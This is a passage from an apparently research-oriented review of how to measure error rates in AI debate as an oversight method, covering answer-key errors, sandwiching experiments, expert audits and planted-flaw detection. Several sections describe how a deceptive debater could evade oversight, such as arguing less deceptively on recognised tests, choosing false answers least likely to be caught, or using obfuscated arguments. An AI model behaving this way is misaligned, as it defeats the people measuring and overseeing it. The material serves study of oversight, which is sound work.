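Even their two subjects, programs and puzzles, produced different kinds of mistakes. Critics objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates but to correct puzzle answers in at most 1.7%. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a critic's false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who isn't running it, while a false rule for a puzzle quickly conflicts with the worked examples.

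Judges also accepted wrong answers for different reasons on puzzles and programs. In 89% to 100% of these errors on puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and then checked the answer against it. On programs, two of the three judges mostly repeated a debater's claims without testing them. The models differed between the two subjects, which may explain part of the difference. Still, measuring only the puzzles would have given a poor idea of how debates about programs go wrong, and both subjects are far easier to check than most research.

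Researchers can choose test questions with known answers but no short refutation, such as the one about RSA-2048. These questions would be harder for debate than programs with failing inputs are, but researchers would still need some reason to think that the arguments they produce resemble the ones expected in practice.

### Debaters who are trying to be right

An error rate also depends on how often debaters defend falsehoods. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a deliberately useless form of oversight, in which an AI system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On school-level maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be wrong less than 10% of the time, which is better than several of the debate results above.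 The same judge would give no protection against a system that tried to mislead it.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the true answer than by arguing for the false one. If the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero. When two copies of the same model debate, speaking simultaneously, this measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy, provided one copy always defends the true answer and the other a false one.

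Carro and colleagues assigned sides in that way. Elasky and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer, so every wrong answer in their data was an honest mistake or a guess. A system trying to deceive might instead pick the false answers that the critic and judge were least likely to catch.

Assigning sides removes only part of this problem. Carro and colleagues chose the false statements themselves instead of letting the debaters choose, so they note that their results describe average cases and not the worst claims an adversary could find. Researchers who assign a false answer must also assume the model will argue for it as skilfully as a system with its own reasons to deceive. Neither study used debaters trained to win, and training can change the error rate, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

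### Debaters who recognise the test

Test questions can also fail to represent real ones because debaters can tell the two apart. Elasky and colleagues' prompts described the task as reviewing a solution to a competitive programming problem and included the problem's contest number, so the debaters had little reason to think that anyone would use the program. In the debate about the input of 0, the critic argued that "the hidden test set contains the edge case".

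Language models can often make this distinction without such obvious clues. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each one was. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

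Li and colleagues also describe earlier results. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found scores of up to 83% overall and 95% on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model might recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of the models that read them, scoring above 70% for each of the six models studied.

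*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models and finds that recognising a test and behaving differently because of it are separate abilities that can diverge substantially. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could spot a test when asked, not whether they would think about it unprompted. None of these results shows a debater withholding obfuscated arguments during tests and then using them in deployment.

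If a debater recognised test questions and argued less deceptively on them, the measured error rate could be far too low. For example, a debater might cause errors in 20% of debates when it argues as deceptively as it can and 2% when it holds back. If it recognises 80% of tests and holds back in those, the measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. Adding more test questions of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

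Researchers can make tests harder to spot by mixing questions with known answers into the ordinary stream of work, in the same format. Li and colleagues built their software to measure how easily models recognise a given benchmark, so it could help researchers choose between sets of test questions. But how test-like a transcript looks also depends on the writing style of the model that produced it. In Li and colleagues' data, writing style accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the models' ranking.

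### Errors in the answer key

So far we have assumed that the answer key is right. If it is sometimes wrong, some correct verdicts will count as errors and some wrong verdicts will count as correct.

Suppose a judge makes a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 debates and is wrong in 20 of them, a true error rate of 2%. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on 50 of the questions (5%), independently of the judge's errors. On average, both will be wrong on one question, and because their answers match there, that error goes uncounted. The other 19 wrong verdicts count as errors, as do 49 correct verdicts on questions where the key is wrong. The measured error rate is therefore 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%, more than three times the true rate.

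In general, for yes-or-no verdicts:

measured error rate = *e* + *k* − 2*j*

Here *e* is the true error rate, *k* is the share of questions on which the key is wrong, and *j* is the share on which the judge and the key are both wrong. If their errors are independent, *j* = *e* × *k*, and someone who knew *k* could calculate the true rate as *e* = (measured rate − *k*) / (1 − 2*k*).

When *k* is larger than *e*, a small error in the estimate of *k* can change the corrected rate a lot. If the measured rate is 6.8% and the key is actually wrong 5% of the time, a researcher who believed the key was wrong 4% of the time would put the true rate at 3.0%, and one who believed 6% would put it at 0.9%.

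Mistakes that the judge shares with the answer key lower the measured error rate. If the judge and the key are each wrong on 50 questions out of 1,000, and 40 of those are the same questions, only 20 verdicts will look wrong. The measured rate is then 2%, while the true rate is 5%. The measured rate is too low whenever the judge shares more than half of the key's mistakes, and it is zero if the judge and the key are wrong on the same questions.

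Weak program tests could easily make the error rate look lower than it is. A judge may accept a faulty program because it works on the obvious cases, and the tests may pass it because they include only those cases. Language models wrote test cases for the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used. These tests are more accurate than the original ones, but they will miss some wrong verdicts if the models that write tests and the models that judge debates overlook the same unusual inputs.

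### What audits of benchmarks have found

An answer key that is wrong 5% of the time would be good by the standards of some well-known benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard maths problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

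Some of those errors may have been in the wording and not in the answer, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. Even so, nobody could have used the original version to tell a judge with a 2% error rate from one with 10%.

Elasky and colleagues found similar problems in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks. They used AI models to review every task and flagged at least one problem in 646 of them (57%). They recorded 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests so weak that trivial programs could pass. Some tasks had several of these problems.

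One task was to write a program that returns the dates from a start date to an end date, including both. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the judge was scored as wrong.

Errors like this bias comparisons between debate and consultancy. A critic in a debate has a reason to point out that a sound program will fail a faulty test, because doing so helps it win, but a lone consultant has no such reason. In earlier debates on the uncorrected BigCodeBench, the judge's false positive rate appeared to be 90% after debate and 30% when the judge saw only the proposed program. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faults in the benchmark.

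Carro and colleagues based their true statements on sources such as NASA, then wrote the false ones to match. No subject experts checked the results. The human error rate was 42%, so a few mistakes in the answer key would make little difference. They would matter much more in a study that claimed an error rate of 1% or 2%.

Checking against an accurate answer key can also miss a failure. Elasky and colleagues tried debates about maths problems that had only a final answer to check, then left them out of the main study. On one problem, the critic approved a wrong final answer. On another, the final answer was right but depended on an unproved claim that the critic had let through. The second debate would count as a success under the key, despite the critic's failure. A debate on the next problem could go wrong if it needed the same claim and the claim was false there.

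Debates can help find errors in an answer key, since an answer that two careful debaters both reject is worth rechecking. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts this way to repair BigCodeBench. However, if reviewers change the key because a debate persuaded them, a misleading argument that fooled the judge might also fool the reviewers. The key would then contain the judge's mistake, and the measured error rate would fall.

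Elasky and colleagues reduced this risk by using several different models as reviewers and running every proposed test against a reference solution. Their reviewers also independently found nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. This suggests that the reviewers catch most faults that users notice, but it is weaker evidence about faults that both users and language models tend to miss, which are the ones most likely to hide a judge's errors.

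## Experts as a check on the verdict

Most questions that developers want debate to settle, such as whether a safety report is misleading, have no answer key. Researchers would naturally ask someone who knows the subject better than the judge to decide which verdicts were wrong. The expert's opinion then becomes the reference standard, which researchers treat as the truth when they score verdicts. This only works if experts notice what the judge missed.

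### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so its ability lies between theirs. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked the idea out in detail and ran a first experiment. The full design has four steps:

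1. Non-experts use an oversight method, such as debate, to get reliable work out of the AI system. They may not ask the experts for help or read what experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that the work is good.
3. The experts examine the result and compare it with what the system does under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. At the end, they report whether any version worked and, if none did, how often it failed and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

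Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with plenty of outdated and mistaken claims. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it, and clinicians judge at the end whether they succeeded.

A debate judge is in the same position as these non-experts. Bowman and colleagues think debate suits sandwiching particularly well because it makes even a well-behaved system argue for wrong answers, which gives the non-experts a realistic challenge.

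In their own, simpler experiment, people chatted with an AI assistant instead of judging a debate, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
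|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI system alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI system | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the AI system | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the AI system alone, but they were still wrong about a quarter of the time. Voting in groups of four helped, but it also produced errors nobody would have suspected. When a group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answer was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories.

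These figures cover only eight people. Bowman and colleagues removed one person from each group of five for doing too well unaided, since someone who beats the AI system doesn't count as a non-expert. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. They also told people the right answer after each question, which is impossible when the answer isn't known.

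*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe the software they want in everyday language and have an AI system build it. The score is the gap between the system's performance under non-expert and expert supervision. A gap of zero would mean the non-experts did as well as the experts, but both groups could still be making the same mistakes.

### What the non-experts already knew

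Catching the AI system's errors may explain little of the gains in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations. On exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent no messages.

Harder questions may lead to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI system's answer.

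A person working with an AI system can outscore either one alone without checking any of the AI system's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. An AI system that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question scores 60%. If the person answers the 40% they know and copies the AI system on the others, the pair scores 40% + 0.6 × 60%, or 76%.

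This strategy stops helping once the AI system knows everything the person knows. It also doesn't protect against a system that misleads people only about subjects they don't understand. On the story questions, where people could not have known the answers beforehand, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its result.

They then ran two experiments on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI system was right on 75% of them.

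In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with the AI system. Those who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted its answers. Another group first read arguments the system had written for both sides, a sort of one-round debate, and was right 73% of the time. In their longer account of this experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported that reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the system got wrong. This benefit didn't show up clearly in overall accuracy because the system was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

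In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This half was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

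Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. Experts who audit debates might do the same if they see the verdict first, so they should answer the question before learning which side won. Recchia and colleagues note that the effect may be weaker in experts and that they did not test debates with several rounds.

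They also know of no published test in which people supervised a leading AI model better with an oversight method than with consultancy where the model chooses its own side. If a debate judge is wrong 24% of the time when checked against experts, the judge is only slightly more accurate than someone who simply believes an AI system that is right 75% of the time.

### Expert consensus as the truth

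On contested public questions, researchers can score judges against what experts have already agreed on. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles.

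The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. They either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds (debate) or questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned side, which was the wrong side half the time (consultancy). The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

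Debate mainly helped judges with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after a consultancy. For sceptical judges, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Debate verdicts were still wrong 29.9% of the time by the experts' labels. This figure covers only claims about COVID-19, because Rahman and colleagues used only AI models to judge the claims about climate change.

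The labels measure departures from expert consensus, which comes close to the truth on well-studied questions such as the one about masks. Rahman and colleagues left out claims that depended heavily on the date, which probably removed some claims on which expert opinion later shifted. If developers asked whether a new safety technique works, experts would not yet have formed a consensus on the answer.

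### Knowing the answer and finding the flaw

An expert who knows only the right answer can count wrong verdicts, as anyone could with an answer key, but can't explain them. For example, a physics teacher who remembers what happens when the ice cube melts can mark a verdict wrong without reading the argument, but would have to find the false step to explain the error.

A correct answer is weak evidence that someone found the flaw. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people answered correctly even though the AI system had got the question wrong when asked directly. In 40, the person caught the system contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the system argued for the right answer during the conversation. The remaining 12 included cases where the person pressed the wrong button or learned nothing useful.

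Experts can help identify why an error happened, which a score alone does not show. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, experts reviewed the research questions GPT-4 had written for the 12 problems it got wrong. They judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. This helps explain why people who followed the suggestions did no better.

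The difficulty with obfuscated arguments is finding the flaw, so an audit should ask experts whether the verdict is wrong and, if so, which step of the winning argument is false. Suppose experts find 12 wrong verdicts and can locate the flaw in eight of them. Those eight are ordinary oversights by the opponent and the judge. The other four may be obfuscated arguments, but a longer search might find those flaws too, so the auditors should record how long the search lasted.

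Barnes's team left such a test undone in 2020, and nobody appears to have published one on the physics transcripts since. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* still lists human trials of debate protocols as future work and describes prover-estimator debate as untested in practice.

### Auditing a thousand verdicts

Experts rarely have time to review every verdict, so an audit has to select some. It can prioritize contested verdicts, in which the loser disputed the result to the end or the judge reported low confidence, but reviewing only those would miss errors that nobody objected to, as when critics in Elasky and colleagues' study endorsed wrong answers.

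Suppose a company has 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them contested. Experts re-judge all 100 and find 12 wrong. They also re-judge 90 verdicts drawn at random from the 900 uncontested ones and find one wrong. One error in 90 suggests about ten in 900, so:

estimated error rate = (12 + 900 × 1/90) / 1,000 = 2.2%

If the experts had reviewed only the contested verdicts, they would have reported 12 errors, or 1.2%, and missed almost half of the estimated total. Nothing in the record would lead anyone to suspect the errors they would have missed.

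The figure of ten is very uncertain because it rests on the single error the experts found. At the usual 95% confidence level, the uncontested verdicts could contain anywhere from one error to about 54, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 6.6%. If the experts had instead re-judged 300 uncontested verdicts and found three wrong, the estimated overall rate would be 2.1%, and the upper limit would fall to about 3.8%. Re-judging the contested verdicts would not narrow this range.

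The random draw also makes the audit harder to manipulate, because it takes place after the debates are over, when debaters can't influence it. Debaters do affect which verdicts are contested, since a debater can keep a debate out of that group by giving up quietly.

These calculations assume that the experts are always right. If they recognise only half of the wrong verdicts they review, the true error rate is about 4.4%. Wrongly faulting sound verdicts matters just as much. An expert who does this for one sound verdict in 100 would be expected to fault about one of the 90 by mistake, so the single error found there might not be an error. Each false alarm in that group adds ten errors to the estimate.

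Having a second expert recheck only the verdicts that the first one faulted would remove many false alarms, but it would never reveal an error the first expert missed, so the estimate could only go down. The second expert should also review some of the other verdicts, without knowing which ones the first expert approved.

Boredom is another problem. The UK AI Security Institute warns that auditors who see almost entirely acceptable material will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures. In this example, an auditor might read 89 sound debates to find one bad one. Mixing in a few debates known to have ended wrongly would give some idea of how many bad debates the auditors miss.

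### When the experts miss it too

An expert with the same training as the judge may make the same mistakes, and an audit by that expert will miss them. This limits what developers can learn from the more careful team that Irving suggested to Wei Dai.

The published figures for expert accuracy are 90% on exam questions and 93.5% on story questions. Bowman and colleagues guessed the first figure for a committee of experts because they knew of no measured score. The second comes from people who had unlimited time to read. If debate's own error rate is only a few per cent, experts who are wrong 6% to 10% of the time cause the same problem as a faulty answer key.

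Disagreement between experts gives a minimum for how often they are wrong. If two experts give different yes-or-no answers to 10% of the questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. This minimum leaves out any errors on questions where they agree. Two experts from the same school of thought might agree on 99% of questions and be wrong together on many of them.

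Some disagreements have no correct resolution because the experts want different things. Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding questions that involve value judgements. It isn't clear what an error rate would measure for the excluded questions.

Sandwiching also fails once the AI system is better than every expert, because nobody is left who can check it. Researchers can sometimes recreate the gap by limiting what the judge knows, as Bowman and colleagues did by giving people only five minutes with a long story. Anyone given half an hour could then act as the expert. But a judge who lacks time may make different mistakes from one who lacks the concepts to follow an argument, however long the debate lasts.

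Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable systems, so that people can eventually do without the experts. The evidence for such a method would still come from systems that experts could check. Anyone using it on a system that nobody can check would have to assume that the method fails no more often there.

### Expanding every branch

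In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues avoid relying on an expert by comparing debate with a thorough but impractical process they call *M*. *M* breaks the original claim into subclaims in every possible way, instead of following one line of dispute, and does the same to each subclaim until none can be divided further. Simulated human judges then decide every small question that remains.

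If each claim could be broken into four subclaims in three different ways, every level would multiply the number of questions by 12. There would be 248,832 questions after five levels and about 62 billion after ten, of which a debate reaches one.

Debate's error rate is at most the rate at which it differs from *M* plus *M*'s error rate on the same questions. For example, if debate differs from *M* on at most 1% of questions and *M* is wrong on at most 2%, debate is wrong on at most 3%.

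Obfuscated arguments can make debate and *M* give different answers, because expanding every branch would expose the false step, while a debate may never reach it. Researchers could measure how often this happens on problems small enough to run *M* in full, without an expert or an answer key. But debaters can also find a false step more easily in a small problem, so the measured rate would probably be too low for larger ones.

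*M* itself could also be wrong. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might define a term differently in two subclaims. Each subclaim would look sound to a judge who saw only that one, so nobody would notice the inconsistency. Some true claims may have no step-by-step argument that a judge could check. For example, a researcher who has seen hundreds of similar projects may rightly sense that one will fail but be unable to give such an argument.

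The simulated judges are another source of error. They might imitate people badly, or even misrepresent human judgement on purpose. Even perfect imitations would copy human biases, and *M* would consult them at each of its billions of endpoints, so checking more branches wouldn't remove a mistake that every judge makes. An expert from outside the debate might notice such a mistake, but an expert could not read 62 billion branches to find a hidden flaw.

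## Planted flaws and the share of them that is caught

To measure a judge's detection rate, the share of flawed arguments that it rejects, researchers can plant flaws in some arguments and leave others sound. They then hold debates about all of them and count the rejections. Because they planted the flaws, they already know which arguments are flawed. The detection rate helps them estimate how many flawed arguments the judge accepts in ordinary use, when nobody knows which arguments have flaws.

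A planted flaw marks the step that the opponent and the judge should have challenged, whereas an answer key shows only that the verdict was wrong. Suppose the opponent names the flaw in 70% of debates and the judge accepts 90% of those objections. When the opponent misses the flaw, the judge notices it unaided a tenth of the time. The detection rate would be 63% + 3%, or 66%. The flaw gets through in 27% of debates because nobody finds it, and in 7% because the judge rejects a correct objection. A better judge might fix most of the 7%, while obfuscated arguments would add to the 27%.

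### Error seeding in software

Software testers were already using a similar method, called error seeding, in the 1970s. Suppose a programmer hides 50 bugs in a program, and a tester finds 40 of them along with 20 bugs that nobody planted. The tester caught 80% of the planted bugs. If real bugs are just as easy to find, those 20 are 80% of the real ones, so the program had about 25 real bugs and about five remain.

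Gerald Weinberg described the technique in 1970 as a way to train and motivate programmers. He borrowed it from a radar system that used it to keep operators alert.

If the 20 real bugs the tester found are only 40% of the total, the program had 50 and 30 remain. The tester could not learn this from the planted bugs. Estimates for debate have the same weakness, and the number of rejections also includes false alarms, because a debate judge sometimes rejects a sound argument. Testers mostly avoid this second problem because they can confirm a bug by running the program.

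### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both problems in 1978, for use with medical screening tests. Researchers now apply it to AI models that grade other models' work. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation, which takes two lines. The judge rejects some flawed arguments and some sound ones, so:

flagged share = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

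Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the flagged share is the share of all arguments that the judge rejects in ordinary use, and the true rate is the share that contain a flaw. The false alarm rate is the share of sound arguments that the judge rejects. If every sound argument supports a true answer, the false alarm rate is the same as the false negative rate from earlier.

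Suppose a judge rejects 100 out of 1,000 arguments, and tests show a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. The true share of flawed arguments is then (10 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 6.7%, which is about 67 arguments. The judge rejected about 53 of these, plus 47 sound arguments, and accepted about 13 flawed ones, which are the undetected failures.

With a detection rate of 40%, the same 100 rejections imply a true rate of 14.3%. The table shows how the estimates change with the detection rate when the flagged share is fixed at 10% and the false alarm rate at 5%.

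| Detection rate | Estimated share of arguments with a flaw | Flawed arguments accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7% | 13 |
| 60% | 9.1% | 36 |
| 40% | 14.3% | 86 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 267 |
| 10% | 100% | 900 |

Halving the detection rate from 80% to 40% roughly doubles the estimated number of flawed arguments but multiplies the number accepted by more than six. With a detection rate below 10%, the formula gives a true rate above 100%, so at least one input must be wrong.

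Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, used the formula to audit BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions, each paired with a database query meant to answer it. Their AI-based system flagged 42.8% of the queries as wrong. On a random sample of 200 hand-checked queries, the system caught 91% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagged 11% of the correct ones. Using the formula, they estimated that about 39% of the queries in BIRD were wrong, with a 95% interval of 33% to 45%.

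These detection rates came from mistakes that were already in the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues didn't need to plant any, because people can work out whether a database query answers a question. They could also have estimated the error rate from the hand-checked sample alone, which contained 68 wrong queries, or 34%, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so the formula did not make the estimate noticeably more precise. Planted flaws are useful when people can't check a random sample as reliably, but then there is no independent figure to compare with the formula's estimate.

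### When the formula stops working

The formula divides by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it therefore assumes that the judge rejects flawed items more often than sound ones. The estimate becomes unstable if the two rates are close, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes.

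Suppose a judge catches 80 of 100 planted flaws. The margin of error on the detection rate is about 8 points, so the true rate in the example above would be between 6.0% and 7.4%. If the judge catches only 15, the margin is about 7 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

When flaws are rare, the false alarm rate is the more important source of error. Suppose 1% of arguments are flawed and the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It will reject 5.75% of arguments, most of them sound. A false alarm rate measured on 500 sound arguments would be uncertain by about 1.9 percentage points either way. Putting both ends of that range into the formula gives an estimated share of flawed arguments anywhere from about 3.5% to less than zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such negative estimates to zero. In that study, an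 AI model with a false alarm rate of 3.2% judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, so the estimate was zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of pairs.

The formula gives no estimate for a judge that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an AI assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. The flagged share, the detection rate and the false alarm rate were all zero, so the formula divides zero by zero, which is undefined.

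In another batch, the system caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. If there were no false alarms, the real number of problems could be about 2 to 16 times the number flagged.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software that passed or failed conversations did not use these notes. A debate judge's written reasons might likewise mention a flaw that the verdict does not reflect. Researchers should decide in advance whether to count such a case as a detection, and apply the same rule to planted flaws, sound arguments and ordinary use.

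### Solutions with flaws that experts have located

Debate researchers mostly check whether the judge reached the right answer. In a longer version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain why they also want to know where the flaw is. If judges do worse on harder questions, they may be getting more confused, or the debaters may be turning to false arguments that the judge finds convincing, in which case training would reward dishonesty. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they know which steps were false.

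*FindTheFlaws* consists of five datasets. Four cover medical questions, graduate-level science questions, questions based on mathematical and scientific theorems, and programming problems, and the fifth combines law, surgery and Lojban. They contain written solutions that experts have checked, with notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Experts wrote the flaws for the graduate-level science questions, and language models inserted those for the theorem questions. In the medical dataset, a model made all the errors by itself, so they are natural flaws that have been located, not planted ones.

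In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave these solutions to eight language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether a solution was flawed and then identify the error. The table gives the best result on each task, which didn't always come from the same model.

| Material | Flawed items | Score for telling flawed from correct | Flawed items where the model named the right error |
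|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 160 | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 191 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Theorem-based questions | 95 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 613 | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments that are right about the program for wrong reasons | 294 | not scored | 40% |

The third column gives an F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions that the model accepted with the share of accepted solutions that were correct. This is not a detection rate, so using the Rogan-Gladen formula would require separate counts of the flawed and correct solutions that the model rejected.

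A model can reject a flawed solution without identifying the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding which solutions had flaws, but worse at naming the flaw. This matters for debate because a judge who rejects an argument for a bad reason may accept the next one that contains the same flaw.

Models were worst at identifying the error when an argument reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. The best model identified it 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. A tester who knows the answer is wrong has a reason to keep looking, but a debate judge doesn't know which answer is wrong.

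People also disagreed about the flaws. A single clinician named the expected error in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. An AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which could have favoured some ways of describing an error over others. Some flaws may therefore have been counted as missed because of differences in wording or opinion.

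Recchia and colleagues tested models working alone, so these figures aren't detection rates for debates. They also caution that their mix of errors may differ from the mix made by deceptive models or models trained in debate.

### Debates with manipulated arguments

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, planted misleading techniques in actual debates. Two language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, using only facts from the story. The stories had known solutions, and the judges had not read the stories.

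Liu and colleagues wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then made versions in which one side's arguments aimed to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement: favouring whatever comes first, favouring longer answers, favouring technical language, and overlooking logical fallacies. The manipulated side accused the real culprit in half of these versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. They made two versions for each combination of story, weakness and side, giving 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates in total.

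Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it was manipulated and how often they chose it when the opposing side was manipulated. If only dishonest debaters used these techniques, the error rate on similar debates would rise by roughly the same amount.

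The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The fallacies, which are the closest match to planted flaws, had an effect of 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0.

Liu and colleagues' 8.6 points measure how far the verdicts moved, so they cannot go into the Rogan-Gladen formula as a detection rate, which is the share of flawed arguments that judges reject. Some of the manipulated arguments might also be sound, since half of them supported the true culprit.

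Their questionnaire came closer to measuring detection. After giving a verdict, 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may have noticed the manipulation and discounted it. But people answered these questions after choosing, so those who already disagreed with a side may have been more inclined to call it manipulative.

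### Comparing planted flaws with natural ones

Planted flaws can be much easier to find than naturally occurring ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) gives some reasons from software testing. Automatically inserted bugs may use odd variable names or do things that don't fit the rest of the program, and testing tools can end up tuned to those signs. According to *IBIR* (2020), testers who plant unrepresentative faults may wrongly conclude that their tests work.

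*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared how often language models miss real and planted bugs. It used 42 hardware designs written in a language for describing computer chips. Each design had a correct version, a version with a real bug left by an AI code generator, and a version with a bug that software planted by changing a single operator. Twelve language models reviewed each version separately without running it. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and nine of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected correct designs about equally often in both comparisons (22% and 21%).

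This threefold difference would hardly affect the estimated number of buggy designs. With detection rates of 94.4% and 98.2% and a false alarm rate of 21%, using the planted rate would make that estimate only about 5% too low. But it would make the estimated number of accepted bugs less than a third of the real number.

Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, whereas an AI code generator's bug is in code written to look right. This probably applies to debate too. A false number swapped into a sound argument may contradict the next step, but a debater who argues for a false conclusion from the start can make all the steps consistent.

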